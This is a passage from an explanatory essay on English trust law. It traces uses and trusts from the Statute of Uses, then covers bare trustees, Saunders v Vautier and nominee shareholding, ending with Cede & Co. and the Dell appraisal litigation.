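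In Holdsworth's account, Chancery refused for about a century to enforce C's use, because the Chancellor was a senior royal official and enforcing it would again have cost the king his wardships. The evidence includes an early report of Chancery cases, in which a man who sells land for £20, trusting the buyer to hold it for him, has no remedy. In about 1605 the Chancellor, Ellesmere, also took the view that there could be no use upon a use.

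Older textbooks treated *Sambach v Dalston* (1635) as the turning point. The published report was a single sentence, and the fuller court record that Yale prints makes the case look much less dramatic. John Price wanted to settle land on himself and his descendants, and then on his wife Margery and hers. The deed conveyed it to Dalston and another man "to the use of them", and only then to the uses Price wanted. Under the rule in *Tyrrel's Case*, this made Dalston, who had outlived the other man, the legal owner.

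By the time of the lawsuit Margery had remarried. She and her new husband blamed an ignorant scrivener for the wording. Dalston replied that Price had chosen it to stop her from defeating the claims of the relatives who were next in line, but admitted that he did not claim the land for himself. The parties therefore disputed only the terms on which Dalston should give up the title, and the court did not have to decide whether a dishonest B could keep the land. It ordered Dalston to convey the title so that Margery could enjoy the land for life but could not cut out the relatives.

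J. H. Baker's 1977 article *The Use upon a Use in Equity* dated Chancery's enforcement of a use upon a use some 75 years earlier than previous accounts had, by drawing attention to *Bertie v Herenden*, a case of 1560. The Duchess of Suffolk, a Protestant, had put land in the name of a lawyer, Herenden, before she fled abroad to escape Queen Mary's persecution. When she returned, he refused to give it back, and Chancery made him do so. The case came only three years after *Tyrrel's Case*, while wardship still brought the Crown an income.

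N. G. Jones's *Trusts for Secrecy* (1995), based on a search of the Chancery records, describes a 1559 case over a trust made by John Dudley, Duke of Northumberland, and counts just over 1,000 trust cases between 1536 and 1600. Some of these would have involved leases or active duties, so the total does not show how often Chancery enforced a use upon a use, but it does show that trusts remained common after the Act.

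The older and newer accounts are partly compatible. Chancery was willing to act in 1560 against a man who was exploiting a refugee's trust in him. But Ellesmere's view shows that it still had no settled rule in favour of C 45 years later. Baker and Jones have disproved the claim that enforcement began with *Sambach*, though Holdsworth may still be right that the Crown's revenue delayed a general rule.

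That rule was in place by the time Nottingham was Chancellor, an office he held until 1682. He justified it by reading the Statute of Uses narrowly, as a cure for the uncertainty about title that the 1484 Act had caused. Jones does not accept this as history because it leaves out the king's need for money. Nottingham was franker about his motives in a case in which a gentleman had tricked his own mother. He wrote that he could help her by calling what looked like a fraud "by the more civil name of a trust".

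Lawyers gradually kept the word "use" for B's interest, which the Act executed, and "trust" for C's. They also learned to leave out A by giving land "unto and to the use of B in trust for C", and a court confirmed in 1827 that B kept the legal title. According to Yale, Nottingham would have objected to this shortcut. B received the land directly under the common law, without needing the Act, so logically the Act should still have been available to execute C's interest.

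### Wills and the end of military tenures

Landowners resented the Act because they could no longer use feoffees to provide for daughters and younger sons after their deaths. The rebels of the Pilgrimage of Grace, a rising in northern England that began in October 1536, included the Act's repeal among their demands. Henry defeated them but later allowed landowners to leave land by will. Tudor Times suggests he could afford to do so because he had by then seized the monasteries' wealth.

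The Statute of Wills of 1540 let owners leave land by will without any feoffees. They could leave all their land held by socage, a tenure without military service, and two-thirds of their land held by knight service. The king or other lord kept his rights over the remaining third. The Commons had rejected essentially the same terms for knight-service land in 1532.

Robert could now have left land worth about £27 a year as he wished. A ten-year wardship over the rest would have brought his lord about £133, compared with £400 from the whole manor. The Crown still expected a good deal of wardship business, and the same Parliament set up the Court of Wards to handle it.

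In 1660 Parliament abolished knight service and turned nearly all freehold land into socage, confirming the practice since 24 February 1645 (1646 in the modern calendar). Owners could now leave all such land by will, and a trust could no longer deprive the king of a wardship. In 1677 the Statute of Frauds required written evidence for most trusts of land, so Parliament was now regulating trusts instead of trying to prevent them. *The rise of uses and trusts in the pre-industrial period* (2025) concludes that the modern trust had more or less taken shape by the eighteenth century.

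The Statute of Uses remained in force until the *Law of Property Act 1925* repealed it. Since then, English conveyancers have been able to give land to a trustee without adding a use for the Statute to execute.

### Whether the Statute failed

In the 1730s Lord Chancellor Hardwicke complained that the Act had done no more than "add at most three words to a conveyance". Chest of Books says that it failed in its chief object of destroying equitable estates, which are interests like C's that only Chancery protected. That fairly describes the Act's effect on trusts of land by 1700, but destroying equitable estates was probably not its chief object. The preamble contains long complaints about secret transfers, disinherited heirs and widows, and the lords' lost payments, and Henry had been pursuing those payments since at least 1530.

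The Act was a temporary success in raising revenue. The Crown had its full wardship rights for four years and then a legal right to a third of the land for about another century. How much it collected is less clear. According to the Ames Foundation's outline, the king's success was short-lived because landowners had found new ways to avoid the payments by the end of the sixteenth century. Ellesmere complained about one of these, putting long leases in trust. In 1612 the Court of Wards tried to counter this by treating a child who inherited a lease as a royal ward, but it did not repeat the experiment.

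The Act was easy to draft around, partly because it could not sensibly apply to every split between title and benefit. Someone who has to manage land for others needs the title, so the Act had to leave active trusts alone, and a landowner could avoid it by giving the trustee some work to do. For other trusts, the Act moved title only when a deed fitted a particular pattern. Once the courts had decided that it would move title from A to B but no further, a careful drafter could have B hold the land for C. The Act did not stop Chancery from holding B to a promise to do so, and as long as some court would enforce that promise, B could own the land in law while C had the benefit.

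The Crown had considered other approaches. The 1529 bill relied on registration, which would have left title and benefit with different people but made the arrangement public. A bill that Hannay dates to 1534 would have extended the 1490 Act by treating the beneficiary as if he held the land at common law. Holdsworth thought this bill almost useless to the king because it would not have stopped wills, but Hannay reads it as stopping them too. Under such a law, the name on the deed matters less because the charge falls on whoever has the benefit, as with modern income tax on the flat in C's example. The bill would have been harder to avoid by adding another title holder, although the king's officers would still have had to find out who the beneficiary was.

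### The five questions

The table compares a simple use after 1536 with a use upon a use in about 1700, when Chancery treated it as a trust.

| Question | "To A to the use of B" | "To A to the use of B to the use of C" |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The deed names A and B, and the Act makes B the legal owner | The deed names all three, and the Act makes B the legal owner |
| Who gives binding instructions? | B | C, if B has no active duties |
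| Who takes the income and the capital? | B | C |
| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | B can defend the title in the common-law courts and does not need Chancery | C, through Chancery, except against an innocent buyer |
| Who answers for the debts? | B | B owes whatever is due from the legal owner, but since 1677 C's creditors can also take the land |

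## Bare trustees

By 1700 a landowner could make B what lawyers now call a bare trustee, who holds the legal title and only has to follow C's orders. Many people are bare trustees without knowing it. English law requires trustees to hold the legal title to any home that two people own together, so a couple who buy a house are normally bare trustees for themselves, as HMRC's *CG34380* explains.

### Competing definitions

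Judges and textbook writers mostly define a bare trustee by how little the trustee has to do. Lord Justice Lewison collected several of their definitions in *Brake & Ors v The Chedington Court Estate Ltd* (2022). *Snell's Equity*, a textbook, describes a trustee whose only duty is to let the beneficiary enjoy the property and to dispose of it as the beneficiary directs. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, wrote in 1989 that the beneficiary is "to all intent, the real owner". The Court of Appeal used the word "dummy" in 1951, and a High Court judge in 2016 called the bare trustee a "mere repository" who only has to preserve the property.

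Lord Justice Millett thought this kind of language went too far. In a 1997 tax case, a solicitor held land for his client, Lady Ingram, and the court had to decide whether he could grant her a valid lease. Millett wrote that the solicitor was not "a mere cypher". He had to convey the land to Lady Ingram or to anyone she chose, but he did not have to obey her other directions, such as an order to grant a lease. If he refused, she could make him convey the land to someone more willing, so his refusal would only have delayed her.

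The test in tax law depends instead on what the beneficiary can do. Under the *Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992*, the beneficiary must be "absolutely entitled as against the trustee", which means having the exclusive right to direct what happens to the property once the trustee has recovered any taxes and costs due from it. The Act also covers a child who would have that right if they were an adult. HMRC's *CG34320* acknowledges that the Act therefore covers more than the bare trusts recognised in general law.

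The two approaches can give different answers. In *Booth v Ellard*, one of HMRC's examples, shareholders who feared a takeover transferred their shares to trustees, who voted all the shares as the majority wished. These trustees had active duties, so they would not count as bare trustees under a test based on passivity. The Court of Appeal still held that they were bare trustees for tax purposes, because each shareholder had a right to get back the same number of shares. The tax test is the better guide to who is in charge, because duties that the beneficiaries can cancel give a trustee little independence.

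### Trustees who have a choice

Suppose a grandmother leaves £300,000 to trustees to divide among her grandchildren as they think best. No grandchild owns any of the money until the trustees choose, so one who asks for £50,000 has no right to receive it. According to *Snell's Equity* (2022), a person in this position has a right to be considered and can stop the trustees from spending the fund on something the trust does not allow.

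Other trustees have no choice about who benefits but do choose the investments. If a widow takes the income from a fund for life and her children then take the capital, she may want high dividends while they want growth. The trustees have to decide between these aims. Neither side can give the trustees orders on its own.

A trust can also become bare over time. In another HMRC example, a will gives property to Miss C "if and when" she reaches 25. At 24 she may still get nothing, but once she turns 25 the property is hers and the trustees must hand it over when she asks.

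### *Saunders v Vautier*

The leading case on a beneficiary's power to end a trust also involved a gift at 25. Richard Wright left his East India Company stock, with a face value of £2,000, to trustees for his great-nephew Daniel Wright Vautier. They were to reinvest the dividends until Vautier turned 25 and then transfer everything to him. Vautier turned 21, then the age of majority, in March 1841. He was about to marry and wanted money to set himself up in business, so he asked the court for the stock four years early.

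The relatives who shared the rest of Wright's estate objected that the will gave Vautier only a payment at 25, so he had no interest in the stock until then. They argued that if he died at 24, the stock would go to them.

The Lord Chancellor rejected this argument in *Saunders v. Vautier* in June 1841. Wright had told his executors to separate the stock from the estate and hold it for Vautier, and had named nobody to take it if Vautier died young. The stock was therefore already Vautier's, and the will had only delayed its delivery. Miss C's case differs from Vautier's because her gift depends on her living to 25.

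The Lord Chancellor's judgment is mostly about the meaning of the will. Lord Langdale stated the wider principle in the court below, saying that a beneficiary whose interest is absolute and secure need not wait to receive the property. A donor therefore cannot give an adult the whole interest in something and also withhold it for the adult's own good.

Later courts applied the principle to groups. The case note *Saunders v Vautier* states that beneficiaries who have full legal capacity and together own the whole beneficial interest can end the trust and tell the trustees where to send the property. The widow and her children could therefore agree to split the fund now if the children are all adults and nobody else could benefit. Even the grandmother's trustees could lose their fund if every possible grandchild was an adult and they all agreed. A grandchild who was still a minor, or the possibility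 of another grandchild, would prevent this unless a court consented on that person's behalf.

This right gives the beneficiary of a bare trust real control. C may not be able to order B to choose a particular tenant, if Millett was right about the limits of a bare trustee's duty to obey. But C can take the title from B at any time and then choose the tenant without B, so B has little reason to resist C's choice.

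### The American rule

American courts give more weight than English courts to the wishes of the person who made the trust. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father had left money in trust to pay his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son asked for the rest before he was 25. Nobody else had any claim to it, so an English court would probably have let him have it. The highest court of Massachusetts made him wait, because the father had been free to decide when his son should have the money.

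Most states have since adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code. Under its model text, a court can end an irrevocable private trust if all the beneficiaries consent and the court finds that the trust no longer serves a "material purpose" of the person who made it. Keeping a large sum from a 22-year-old can be such a purpose. The difference matters less for a trust like the one over C's flat, which nobody set up to restrain C. Some states go further than England for land held on a wholly passive trust, because they still have their own versions of the Statute of Uses, which move the title straight to the beneficiary.

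### How one instruction can move title and benefit

C may want someone else to have the property. In *Vandervell v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1966), the House of Lords had to decide whether an instruction to a bare trustee was enough to transfer the benefit as well as the title.

Guy Vandervell, an engineer who controlled a manufacturing company, wanted to give £150,000 to the Royal College of Surgeons. A bank held 100,000 of his company's shares for him. In November 1958 he wrote to his accountant that he had decided to give these shares to the college, and the bank transferred them. According to some accounts, he gave the order orally. The company then paid the college £250,000 in dividends over two tax years.

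The Inland Revenue taxed Vandervell on the dividends as if they were his own income. It relied on a rule in the Law of Property Act 1925 that a person must use signed writing to dispose of an existing beneficial interest. Vandervell had signed no separate document giving his beneficial interest to the college, so the Revenue argued that the college had only the legal title and held the shares for him.

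The judges unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Upjohn explained in *Vandervell v IRC* that the rule exists to prevent secret dealings that leave a trustee unsure who the beneficiaries are. That danger arises if C gives the benefit to D while B keeps the title, but not if C tells B to transfer the title to D and intends D to have the benefit too, because B then has nothing left to hold. In Upjohn's words, "the greater includes the less". C's intention still matters, because transferring the title to a new trustee does not give that trustee the benefit.

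The article *Vandervell v. I.R.C. A Case of Overreaching* (2002) calls the decision "difficult to explain but highly convenient". It is convenient in share dealing, for example, because requiring a second document for every sale would add cost and protect hardly anyone. B must still complete any formalities the title itself requires, such as a signed deed and registration for the flat.

Vandervell nevertheless lost his case. The college had given a trustee company an option to buy the shares back for £5,000, and nobody had settled whom the company held the option for. The judges decided by three to two that it held the option for Vandervell himself. Upjohn said, in a passage quoted in the case note *Vandervell v Inland Revenue Commissioners*, that a beneficial interest its owner fails to give away "must remain in him". Vandervell had therefore not given up the shares completely, and he owed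 the tax.

### Why capital gains tax ignores the bare trustee

For capital gains tax, the 1992 Act treats the property as if it belonged directly to the beneficiary, and whatever the trustee does with it as the beneficiary's act. It also disregards transfers between the trustee and the beneficiary.

Suppose C paid £200,000 for the flat now worth £300,000. If B sells it to a stranger, C makes a £100,000 gain and owes any tax on it. If B instead transfers the title to C, there is no gain to tax, because C owns the same flat as before.

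If B were taxed, B would owe tax on C's money, and C could reduce the bill by spreading assets among several title holders, each with their own tax-free allowance. HMRC's *CG10720* applies the same approach to other people who sell property on an owner's behalf, such as receivers and liquidators.

### What the title holder keeps

B has duties that C's instructions do not remove. *Snell's Equity* lists an "irreducible core" of duties that no trust deed can exclude. A trustee must not defraud the beneficiary, must account for the property and must keep it separate from the trustee's own. This separation protects C if B becomes insolvent, because B's personal creditors cannot take the flat.

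B should also refuse an unlawful instruction. If C tells B to sign a false statement to HM Land Registry or to let the flat without the licence it needs, C's right to direct the property is no defence for B. B must also make sure the instruction is valid. In the 1467 case, the feoffee who obeyed a married woman and her husband had to compensate her because the order did not bind her.

B's greatest power lies in dealing with outsiders, because even a sale in breach of trust can bind C. C can usually recover the property from whoever receives it, except a buyer who acts in good faith, gives value, obtains the legal title and has no notice of the trust. Notice includes anything that reasonable checks would have revealed, even if the buyer made none. Someone who receives the property as a gift must return it, even if they knew nothing of the trust.

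For registered land, whether a beneficiary's interest binds a buyer depends more on the register and on who occupies the land than on what the buyer knew. In *Hodgson v Marks* (1971), Mrs Hodgson transferred her house to her lodger, Mr Evans, who was to hold it for her. He sold it to Mr Marks without her consent. Because she was still living there, her interest bound Marks and took priority over the mortgage Marks had granted. C has let the flat to a tenant and lives elsewhere, so C could not rely on occupation and would need the restriction on the register.

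### Debts and the right to be repaid

A trust is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a contract. If the bare trustee of a flat hires a roofer for £8,000, the trustee owes the money, unless the roofer has agreed to be paid only from the trust property. The trustee can recover the money from the rent or the flat. If the trust property is worth too little, the trustee needs a claim against the beneficiary personally to recover the rest.

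The title holder's risk can be large. In *Rollerteam Limited v Linda Riley & Anor* (2023), Deputy Master Bowles describes a house in Battersea that Linda Riley held on trust for a company controlled by her half-brother. The mortgage of about £750,000 was in her name. The company was supposed to take over the payments under a 2013 family settlement. When the company sued her for the house with vacant possession, she counterclaimed for mortgage payments she said it had failed to reimburse.

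*Hardoon v Belilios* (1901) established when a beneficiary must personally repay the trustee. Hardoon worked for a firm of brokers in Hong Kong that had put some bank shares in his name. Belilios later became the sole beneficial owner, but Hardoon's name stayed on the register. The shares were only partly paid, so the bank could call on the registered holder to pay the rest of their price. When the bank failed, Hardoon faced these calls, although he had never stood to gain from the shares.

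Suppose he had held 100 shares priced at £10 each, and earlier holders had paid £4 per share. A call for the balance would cost him £600. Selling the shares would not help, because shares in a failed bank are worthless.

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, held that Belilios had to indemnify the trustee even though Belilios had not created the trust. Lord Lindley reasoned that a person who takes all the benefit of property should also bear its burdens. According to the official summary quoted by J. C. Campbell in a submission to the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, the rule applies to an adult beneficiary of full capacity unless a contract provides otherwise.

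Lindley limited the rule soon afterwards in *Wise v The Perpetual Trustee Company Limited*, decided in December 1902. A trustee for a club could not make its members pay personally, because people who join a club expect to owe only their subscriptions. In a submission made while the Commission was considering whether to change or abolish the rule, Campbell asks whether Lindley had stated it too broadly. The case for keeping the rule is strongest on facts like Hardoon's, where one adult would have taken the whole profit, and weaker where a beneficiary has only a small share or no power to end the trust.

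The claim against the property is usually safer than the claim against C. *Equity Trust (Jersey) Ltd v Halabi*, in The Weekly Law Reports (2023), concerned former trustees who had handed over the assets before recovering what they were owed. The Privy Council held that a trustee's right to repayment is an interest in the property and survives the handover. A majority also decided that old and new trustees should share in proportion to their claims if the assets can't cover them all. B can therefore transfer the flat to C's new trustee and still have some security for the roofer's £8,000.

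### Whether a bare trustee has "no real say"

People often say that a bare trustee has no real say over the property, and this is true of B's rights against C. B cannot keep the rent, live in the flat without C's consent or insist on remaining trustee. A court would enforce C's wishes on each point.

But C may need that court. In *Brake*, Mr and Mrs Brake were two of the three registered owners of the cottage. They had become bankrupt, and the whole benefit belonged to Mr Swift, the insolvency practitioner collecting their property for their creditors. In January 2019 he authorised a company to take possession, and its team changed the locks without a court order. The Court of Appeal declared this unlawful. Swift's right came from equity, so he needed a court to enforce it before he could evict the legal owners. Lewison reached this conclusion reluctantly and thought a court would very likely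 have removed the Brakes if Swift had asked.

Swift had several lawful options, which the Brakes' barrister listed in an exchange that Judge Paul Matthews quoted in *Patley Wood Farm LLP & Ors v Kristina Kicks & Anor* (2022). He could have called for the title under *Saunders v Vautier*, removed the Brakes as trustees, or asked a court to order them to let him in. These options take time and money. According to the company's solicitors in the same judgment, removing the Brakes from a neighbouring house took over three years and cost more than £1 million. The Brakes were not trustees of that house, but the figures show how slow and expensive it can be to remove a determined occupier, even for an owner with a good legal case.

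The statement is wrong as regards third parties. The tenant pays B, the roofer sues B and a buyer needs B's signature. If B sells the flat to an innocent buyer for £300,000 and gambles the money away, C has a valid claim against B, but B cannot pay. C's control therefore depends on C's ability to reach a court before B acts or to recover the money afterwards.

### The five questions

The table compares C's position with that of the grandchildren whose trustees choose who benefits. When a nominee holds shares, the answers are usually those in the middle column.

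| Question | Bare trust for one adult | Trust with a choice of beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The trustee's | The trustees' |
| Who gives binding instructions? | The beneficiary, at least on who gets the property, but outsiders can rely on the trustee's signature | Nobody; the trustees decide within the terms of the trust |
| Who takes the income and the capital? | The beneficiary | Whichever grandchildren the trustees choose |
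| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | The beneficiary, by calling for the title or going to court, except against an innocent buyer | Any grandchild can sue over a misuse of the fund, but only all possible beneficiaries together can end the trust |
| Who answers for the debts? | The trustee pays outsiders, then recovers from the property or, under *Hardoon*, from the beneficiary, who also owes the capital gains tax | The trustees pay outsiders and the capital gains tax, then normally recover only from the fund |

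## Nominee shareholders

Nominee shareholders are usually bare trustees. Some are friends or relatives who hold shares in a small private company. Others are companies that exist only to hold title, and one of these holds most of the shares in American public companies.

### Why a company deals only with the registered holder

A company's register of members is the official list of its shareholders. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company registered in England and Wales or Northern Ireland must not enter "notice of any trust" on it. *Trusts not to be entered on register*, a section of the 1908 Companies Act, has almost the same wording. The rule saves the company from having to find out who benefits from each shareholding. If a nominee and an investor disagree about a dividend, the company can pay the nominee and leave them to settle the matter.

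The company treats votes in the same way. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v J Bibby and Sons Limited* (1945), a company's tax depended on whether its directors had "a controlling interest". They were the registered holders of more than half of the ordinary shares, but they held some of these as trustees. The House of Lords counted the trust shares. Lord Macmillan said that the company must accept a shareholder's vote even if it breaches a duty to someone else, and that "the remedy for such breach lies elsewhere". Lord Russell added that a vote would count even if cast in defiance of a court injunction. The resolution would then bind the company until someone had it rescinded.

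Macmillan referred to *Puddephatt v Leith* (1916), where the remedy was a court order. A borrower had mortgaged shares, and the lender's name was on the register. As a later judgment published by Tax Management India explains, the lender had expressly agreed to vote as the borrower asked, and the borrower asked the court to enforce this agreement. Mr Justice Sargant did so. The agreement therefore bound the lender, although the company could ignore it.

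An investor can use this remedy even when the company refuses to recognise the investor. In a Bombay case decided by Pratt (1922), a firm had bought shares in the David Mills Company, but the directors refused to register the firm's nominees. The firm wanted to change the company's rules to limit the directors' power to refuse registration, so it sued the registered holder of 17 of the shares to make him vote as it wished. According to a summary by Tax Management India, the court accepted that he had to act for the firm's benefit.

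Investors sometimes benefit from the rule that a company looks only at the names on its register. In *Pender v Lushington* (1877, judy.legal), the company gave members one vote for every ten shares, up to 100 votes each. A person with 3,000 shares would have had 100 votes in their own name, but could have 300 by dividing the shares equally among three nominees. The chairman rejected votes cast by such nominees, and the court made the company count them.

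But the same rule can deprive investors of rights that Parliament meant them to have. When a public company decides to become private, holders of at least 5% of its shares can ask a court to cancel the decision. Three investors with about 6% of one English company tried this in *Eckerle*, a 2013 case described in Mayer Brown's *So What Does A "Shareholder", "Member" And "Holder" Of Shares Really Mean?* (2013). A Bank of New York nominee held legal title to their shares, which traded in Germany. The court decided that the three were not "holders", although the company had let them vote at some of its annual meetings.

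The nominee could not bring the claim for the indirect investors either. The Act excludes anyone who voted for the change, and a nominee that votes both ways for different clients counts as having voted in favour. The judge admitted that this left them without the intended protection, but thought he would need an extremely strong reason to depart from the usual meaning of "holder".

### The documents in a private arrangement

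Suppose Maya pays £50,000 for 100 shares in a private company and wants her colleague Tom to appear on the register. Four documents can protect her, each against a different risk.

The declaration of trust secures her beneficial interest. In it, Tom states that he holds the shares for Maya and promises to pay her the dividends and transfer the shares when she asks. A trust of shares doesn't have to be in writing, but UKcorporator's *No shares held on trust*, a guide from a company-formation business, sensibly recommends a document. Like C's declaration for the flat, a written declaration gives Maya evidence to show HMRC, and also Tom's creditors if he goes bankrupt.

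Voting instructions secure Maya's control over company decisions. Tom can promise in the declaration to vote as she directs, and she can then write to him before each meeting. She could also have him appoint her as his proxy, so that she votes in his place. If Tom intends to disobey, she needs to go to court before the meeting, because the company will count whatever vote he casts.

An undated transfer form lets Maya replace Tom as shareholder without his further help. Tom signs the form but leaves the date and the new holder's name blank, and Maya keeps it with the share certificate. When she wants the shares in her own name or a buyer's, she fills in the blanks and sends both documents to the company. The form is less useful if the company's rules let the directors refuse new members, as the David Mills directors did. If they refuse, Maya is still entitled to the dividends, but Tom remains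 the shareholder.

With a power of attorney, Maya can sign other documents in Tom's name, such as a proxy form or a written shareholders' resolution. An ordinary power ends if Tom cancels it or dies. But under the Powers of Attorney Act 1971, he can make the power irrevocable if its purpose is to secure Maya's interest in the shares.

Even with all four documents, Tom could still sell the shares to an innocent buyer. Keeping the certificate makes this harder, because companies normally ask for it before they register a transfer. If Tom refuses to return the shares, a court can force him to. In *Gujadhur and others v Gujadhur and Another* (2007), nominees in a Mauritian family company argued that the agreement to return the shares was too old to enforce, but the Privy Council granted an order against them.

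### How Cede & Co. holds listed shares

An American who buys listed shares through a broker usually holds them through a nominee called Cede & Co., which acts for the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository for American securities. Investors call this holding in "street name".

The system grew out of a paperwork crisis, which *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (Laster, 2015) describes in detail. In the late 1960s, each sale of shares normally meant delivering a paper certificate and often issuing a new one. Brokers could not keep up, certificates piled "halfway to the ceiling" in some offices, and the exchanges shortened their trading hours. Members of the New York Stock Exchange created DTC in 1973. Two years later Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to end the physical movement of certificates between brokers.

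DTC keeps the title in Cede's name while the shares change hands. Laster cites estimates that DTC holds about three-quarters of the shares in public companies. More than 800 banks and brokers had accounts with it in 2015. Cede's share of a single company can be higher, as in August 2013, when it held 87% of the shares in the computer maker Dell (1,535,558,891 of 1,758,001,669). The markets need a permanent title holder partly because of the volume of trading, which averaged about four million trades a day in 2014 on the New York Stock Exchange alone.

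Suppose Ana owns 200 shares in a company through her broker. Three sets of records are involved:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The company's register | Cede holds 100 million shares |
| DTC's accounts | Ana's broker has 60,000 of them |
| The broker's accounts | Ana has 200 of the 60,000 |

None of the 100 million shares is specifically Ana's, because DTC holds them all as one pool. If she sells 200 shares to a customer of another broker, DTC subtracts 200 from her broker's account and adds 200 to the other broker's, and the company's register does not change.

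Dividends pass down through the same accounts. If the company pays 50 cents a share, Cede is due $50 million, Ana's broker $30,000 and Ana $100. Delaware's commercial code requires DTC and the broker to collect the payment and pass it on.

Voting takes more steps, because Cede initially holds the right to vote the shares but Ana decides how to use it. DTC signs an omnibus proxy, a single document that transfers Cede's votes to the banks and brokers with DTC accounts. Most of them pay the company Broadridge to collect their customers' instructions and cast the votes. Broadridge sends Ana a form, adds her 200 votes to those of the broker's other customers, and submits the totals. Stock exchange rules generally forbid the broker to vote her shares on important matters, such as mergers, without her instructions.

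For some purposes, federal law treats the banks and brokers as the holders of record instead of Cede, but Delaware company law, which governed Dell, treated Cede as the holder.

London investors have more choice. As Mayer Brown explained in 2013, a person can have an account in CREST, the London settlement system, and stay on the company's register. Small investors tend to use a nominee because it costs less.

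### The nominee change that ended five funds' claims

In 2013 Dell's founder, Michael Dell, and the investment firm Silver Lake bought out the company's other shareholders for $13.75 a share, plus a special dividend worth about 13 cents. Some investors thought this was too little. Delaware law gave them a right called appraisal, under which a court decides the fair value of the shares and the company pays that amount with interest. At the time, only a holder of record could use it. The holder must not have voted for the merger and had to keep the shares until it took effect.

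Five investment funds and pension plans held at least 922,975 Dell shares through JP Morgan and Bank of New York Mellon. (A later opinion gives the figure as 1,675,666.) On 12 July 2013 Cede demanded appraisal on their behalf. DTC then took the shares out of its pool and had paper certificates issued in Cede's name, so that it would not accidentally exchange these shares for the merger price along with everyone else's.

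DTC delivered the certificates to the two banks, whose internal rules did not let them store certificates in another firm's name. In August, at the banks' request, Dell's transfer agent (the firm that kept its share register) reissued the certificates in the names of the banks' own nominees, such as Hare & Co. and Cudd & Co. The merger closed on 29 October.

In July 2015 Laster ruled that the funds had lost their right to appraisal because the holder of record had changed from Cede to the new nominees before the merger closed. The same funds had owned the beneficial interest throughout, and the same banks had looked after it. The funds had given the banks general authority for back-office transfers but had not requested or specifically approved these.

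Laster disliked the result. He would have preferred to treat the banks as the holders of record, as federal law does, in which case nothing relevant would have changed, but earlier Delaware decisions prevented him. Delaware later amended the law, and since 2022 a beneficial owner has been able to demand appraisal in its own name.

### The mistaken vote on T. Rowe's shares

T. Rowe Price, an investment manager, publicly opposed the Dell buyout. Its funds and clients made up the largest group seeking appraisal, but their shares were voted for the merger. Laster's May 2016 opinion in *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* reconstructs how this happened.

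T. Rowe sent its votes through Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that gives voting advice and passes on instructions. For each meeting, T. Rowe's software filled in default votes, which supported any merger that management recommended. On 16 July 2013 a T. Rowe employee changed the vote on the merger to "against", and ISS confirmed receipt of the change.

Dell then postponed the meeting three times, and T. Rowe checked after each postponement that its instruction was still in place. But on 4 September the ISS system replaced the old meeting record with a new one for the final meeting, which deleted the instruction. T. Rowe's software filled in its standard votes again. Nobody at T. Rowe checked this time, so ISS sent a vote "for" the merger to Broadridge, which cast it on 12 September through Dell's representatives.

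T. Rowe discovered the problem only after eight of the funds filed their annual voting reports in August 2014. The reports showed that the funds had voted for a deal T. Rowe had opposed, and people began to ask why.

T. Rowe might still have won if its votes had been untraceable. In earlier cases, Delaware judges had looked only at Cede's total votes, because no one could tell how it had voted a particular investor's shares. Cede cast almost 398 million votes against the Dell merger, about ten times the number of shares whose holders had demanded appraisal. But Broadridge had given each T. Rowe holding its own control number, and the numbers proved that Cede had voted those shares in favour. In May 2016 Laster therefore ruled that T. Rowe's funds and clients were entitled only to the merger price, without interest.

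The five funds' case is stronger evidence than this ruling that an investor can lose rights because of who holds legal title. An investor on Dell's own register who voted for the merger by mistake would also have lost the right to appraisal. The five funds made no such mistake, and they lost because of a change of name that did not affect who owned the investment.

### What the lost claims were worth

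On 31 May 2016, less than three weeks after the T. Rowe ruling, Laster valued Dell at $17.62 a share, $3.87 above the merger price. According to Laster's October 2016 opinion on legal fees in *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc*, the T. Rowe ruling had removed 30,730,930 shares from the case. At $3.87 each, the lost claims were worth about $119 million before interest. All the rulings on who could claim removed about 86% of the original 38.8 million shares. The excluded claimants included 22 whose demands the holder of record had not signed.

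T. Rowe Price (2016) announced in June that it would pay affected clients up to about $194 million to cover the difference in value and the interest. Dell then agreed to pay $28 million on top of the merger price to settle with T. Rowe's side, and the Delaware Court of Chancery (2016) approved a settlement that also included the five funds. T. Rowe Price (2017) put its final charge at $166.2 million and reported recovering $100 million from insurers. T. Rowe Price's *Annual Report 2017* records a further $50 million from insurance. After insurance, the error cost the firm about $16 million before tax.

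The claims turned out to be worth less than they had seemed in 2016. In December 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court overturned the $17.62 valuation. The merger price was already 37% above the average market price over the 90 days before news of a deal affected the shares, according to Justia's *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Global Event Driven Master Fund Ltd, et al*. Magnetar, a group of funds with the largest remaining claim, settled in May 2018 for $13.75 a share plus interest. Dell's lawyer, Williams (2018), told the court in *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* that Dell would offer the same terms to everyone else with a valid claim.

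A valid claim was therefore worth only the interest, which was still a large sum. The figures in the fees opinion imply that interest had reached about 16% by the end of May 2016, or $2.21 on a $13.75 share. On T. Rowe's shares, that comes to about $68 million, compared with the $28 million Dell paid in the settlement. Although the appraisal law had given T. Rowe's clients nothing, they may have done better than Magnetar, because T. Rowe chose to compensate them based on the $17.62 valuation.

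### Whether a nominee controls a company

UK legal rules differ, even within the tax system, on whether the nominee or the investor has control. For VAT group registration, which is open to companies under common control, HMRC treats the investor as having control, as in its example of the 100 shares.

By contrast, the corporation tax rules that link small companies together treat a trustee who holds most of a company's shares as controlling it, according to HMRC's *Corporation Tax* manual. A solicitor who held most of the shares in two unrelated family businesses as trustee would therefore control both, and the rules would treat the businesses as associated. A separate provision avoids this result by disregarding the trustee's powers if the companies have no other past or present connection.

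A third answer came from the litigation over Box Clever, a television rental business whose pension scheme had a deficit of about £115 million. The Pensions Regulator wanted five companies in the ITV group to support the scheme, but it could require this only if those companies were connected or associated with the employers. That depended on a test in the Insolvency Act 1986, under which a person controls a company if they are entitled to exercise at least one-third of its votes, or to control how someone else exercises them.

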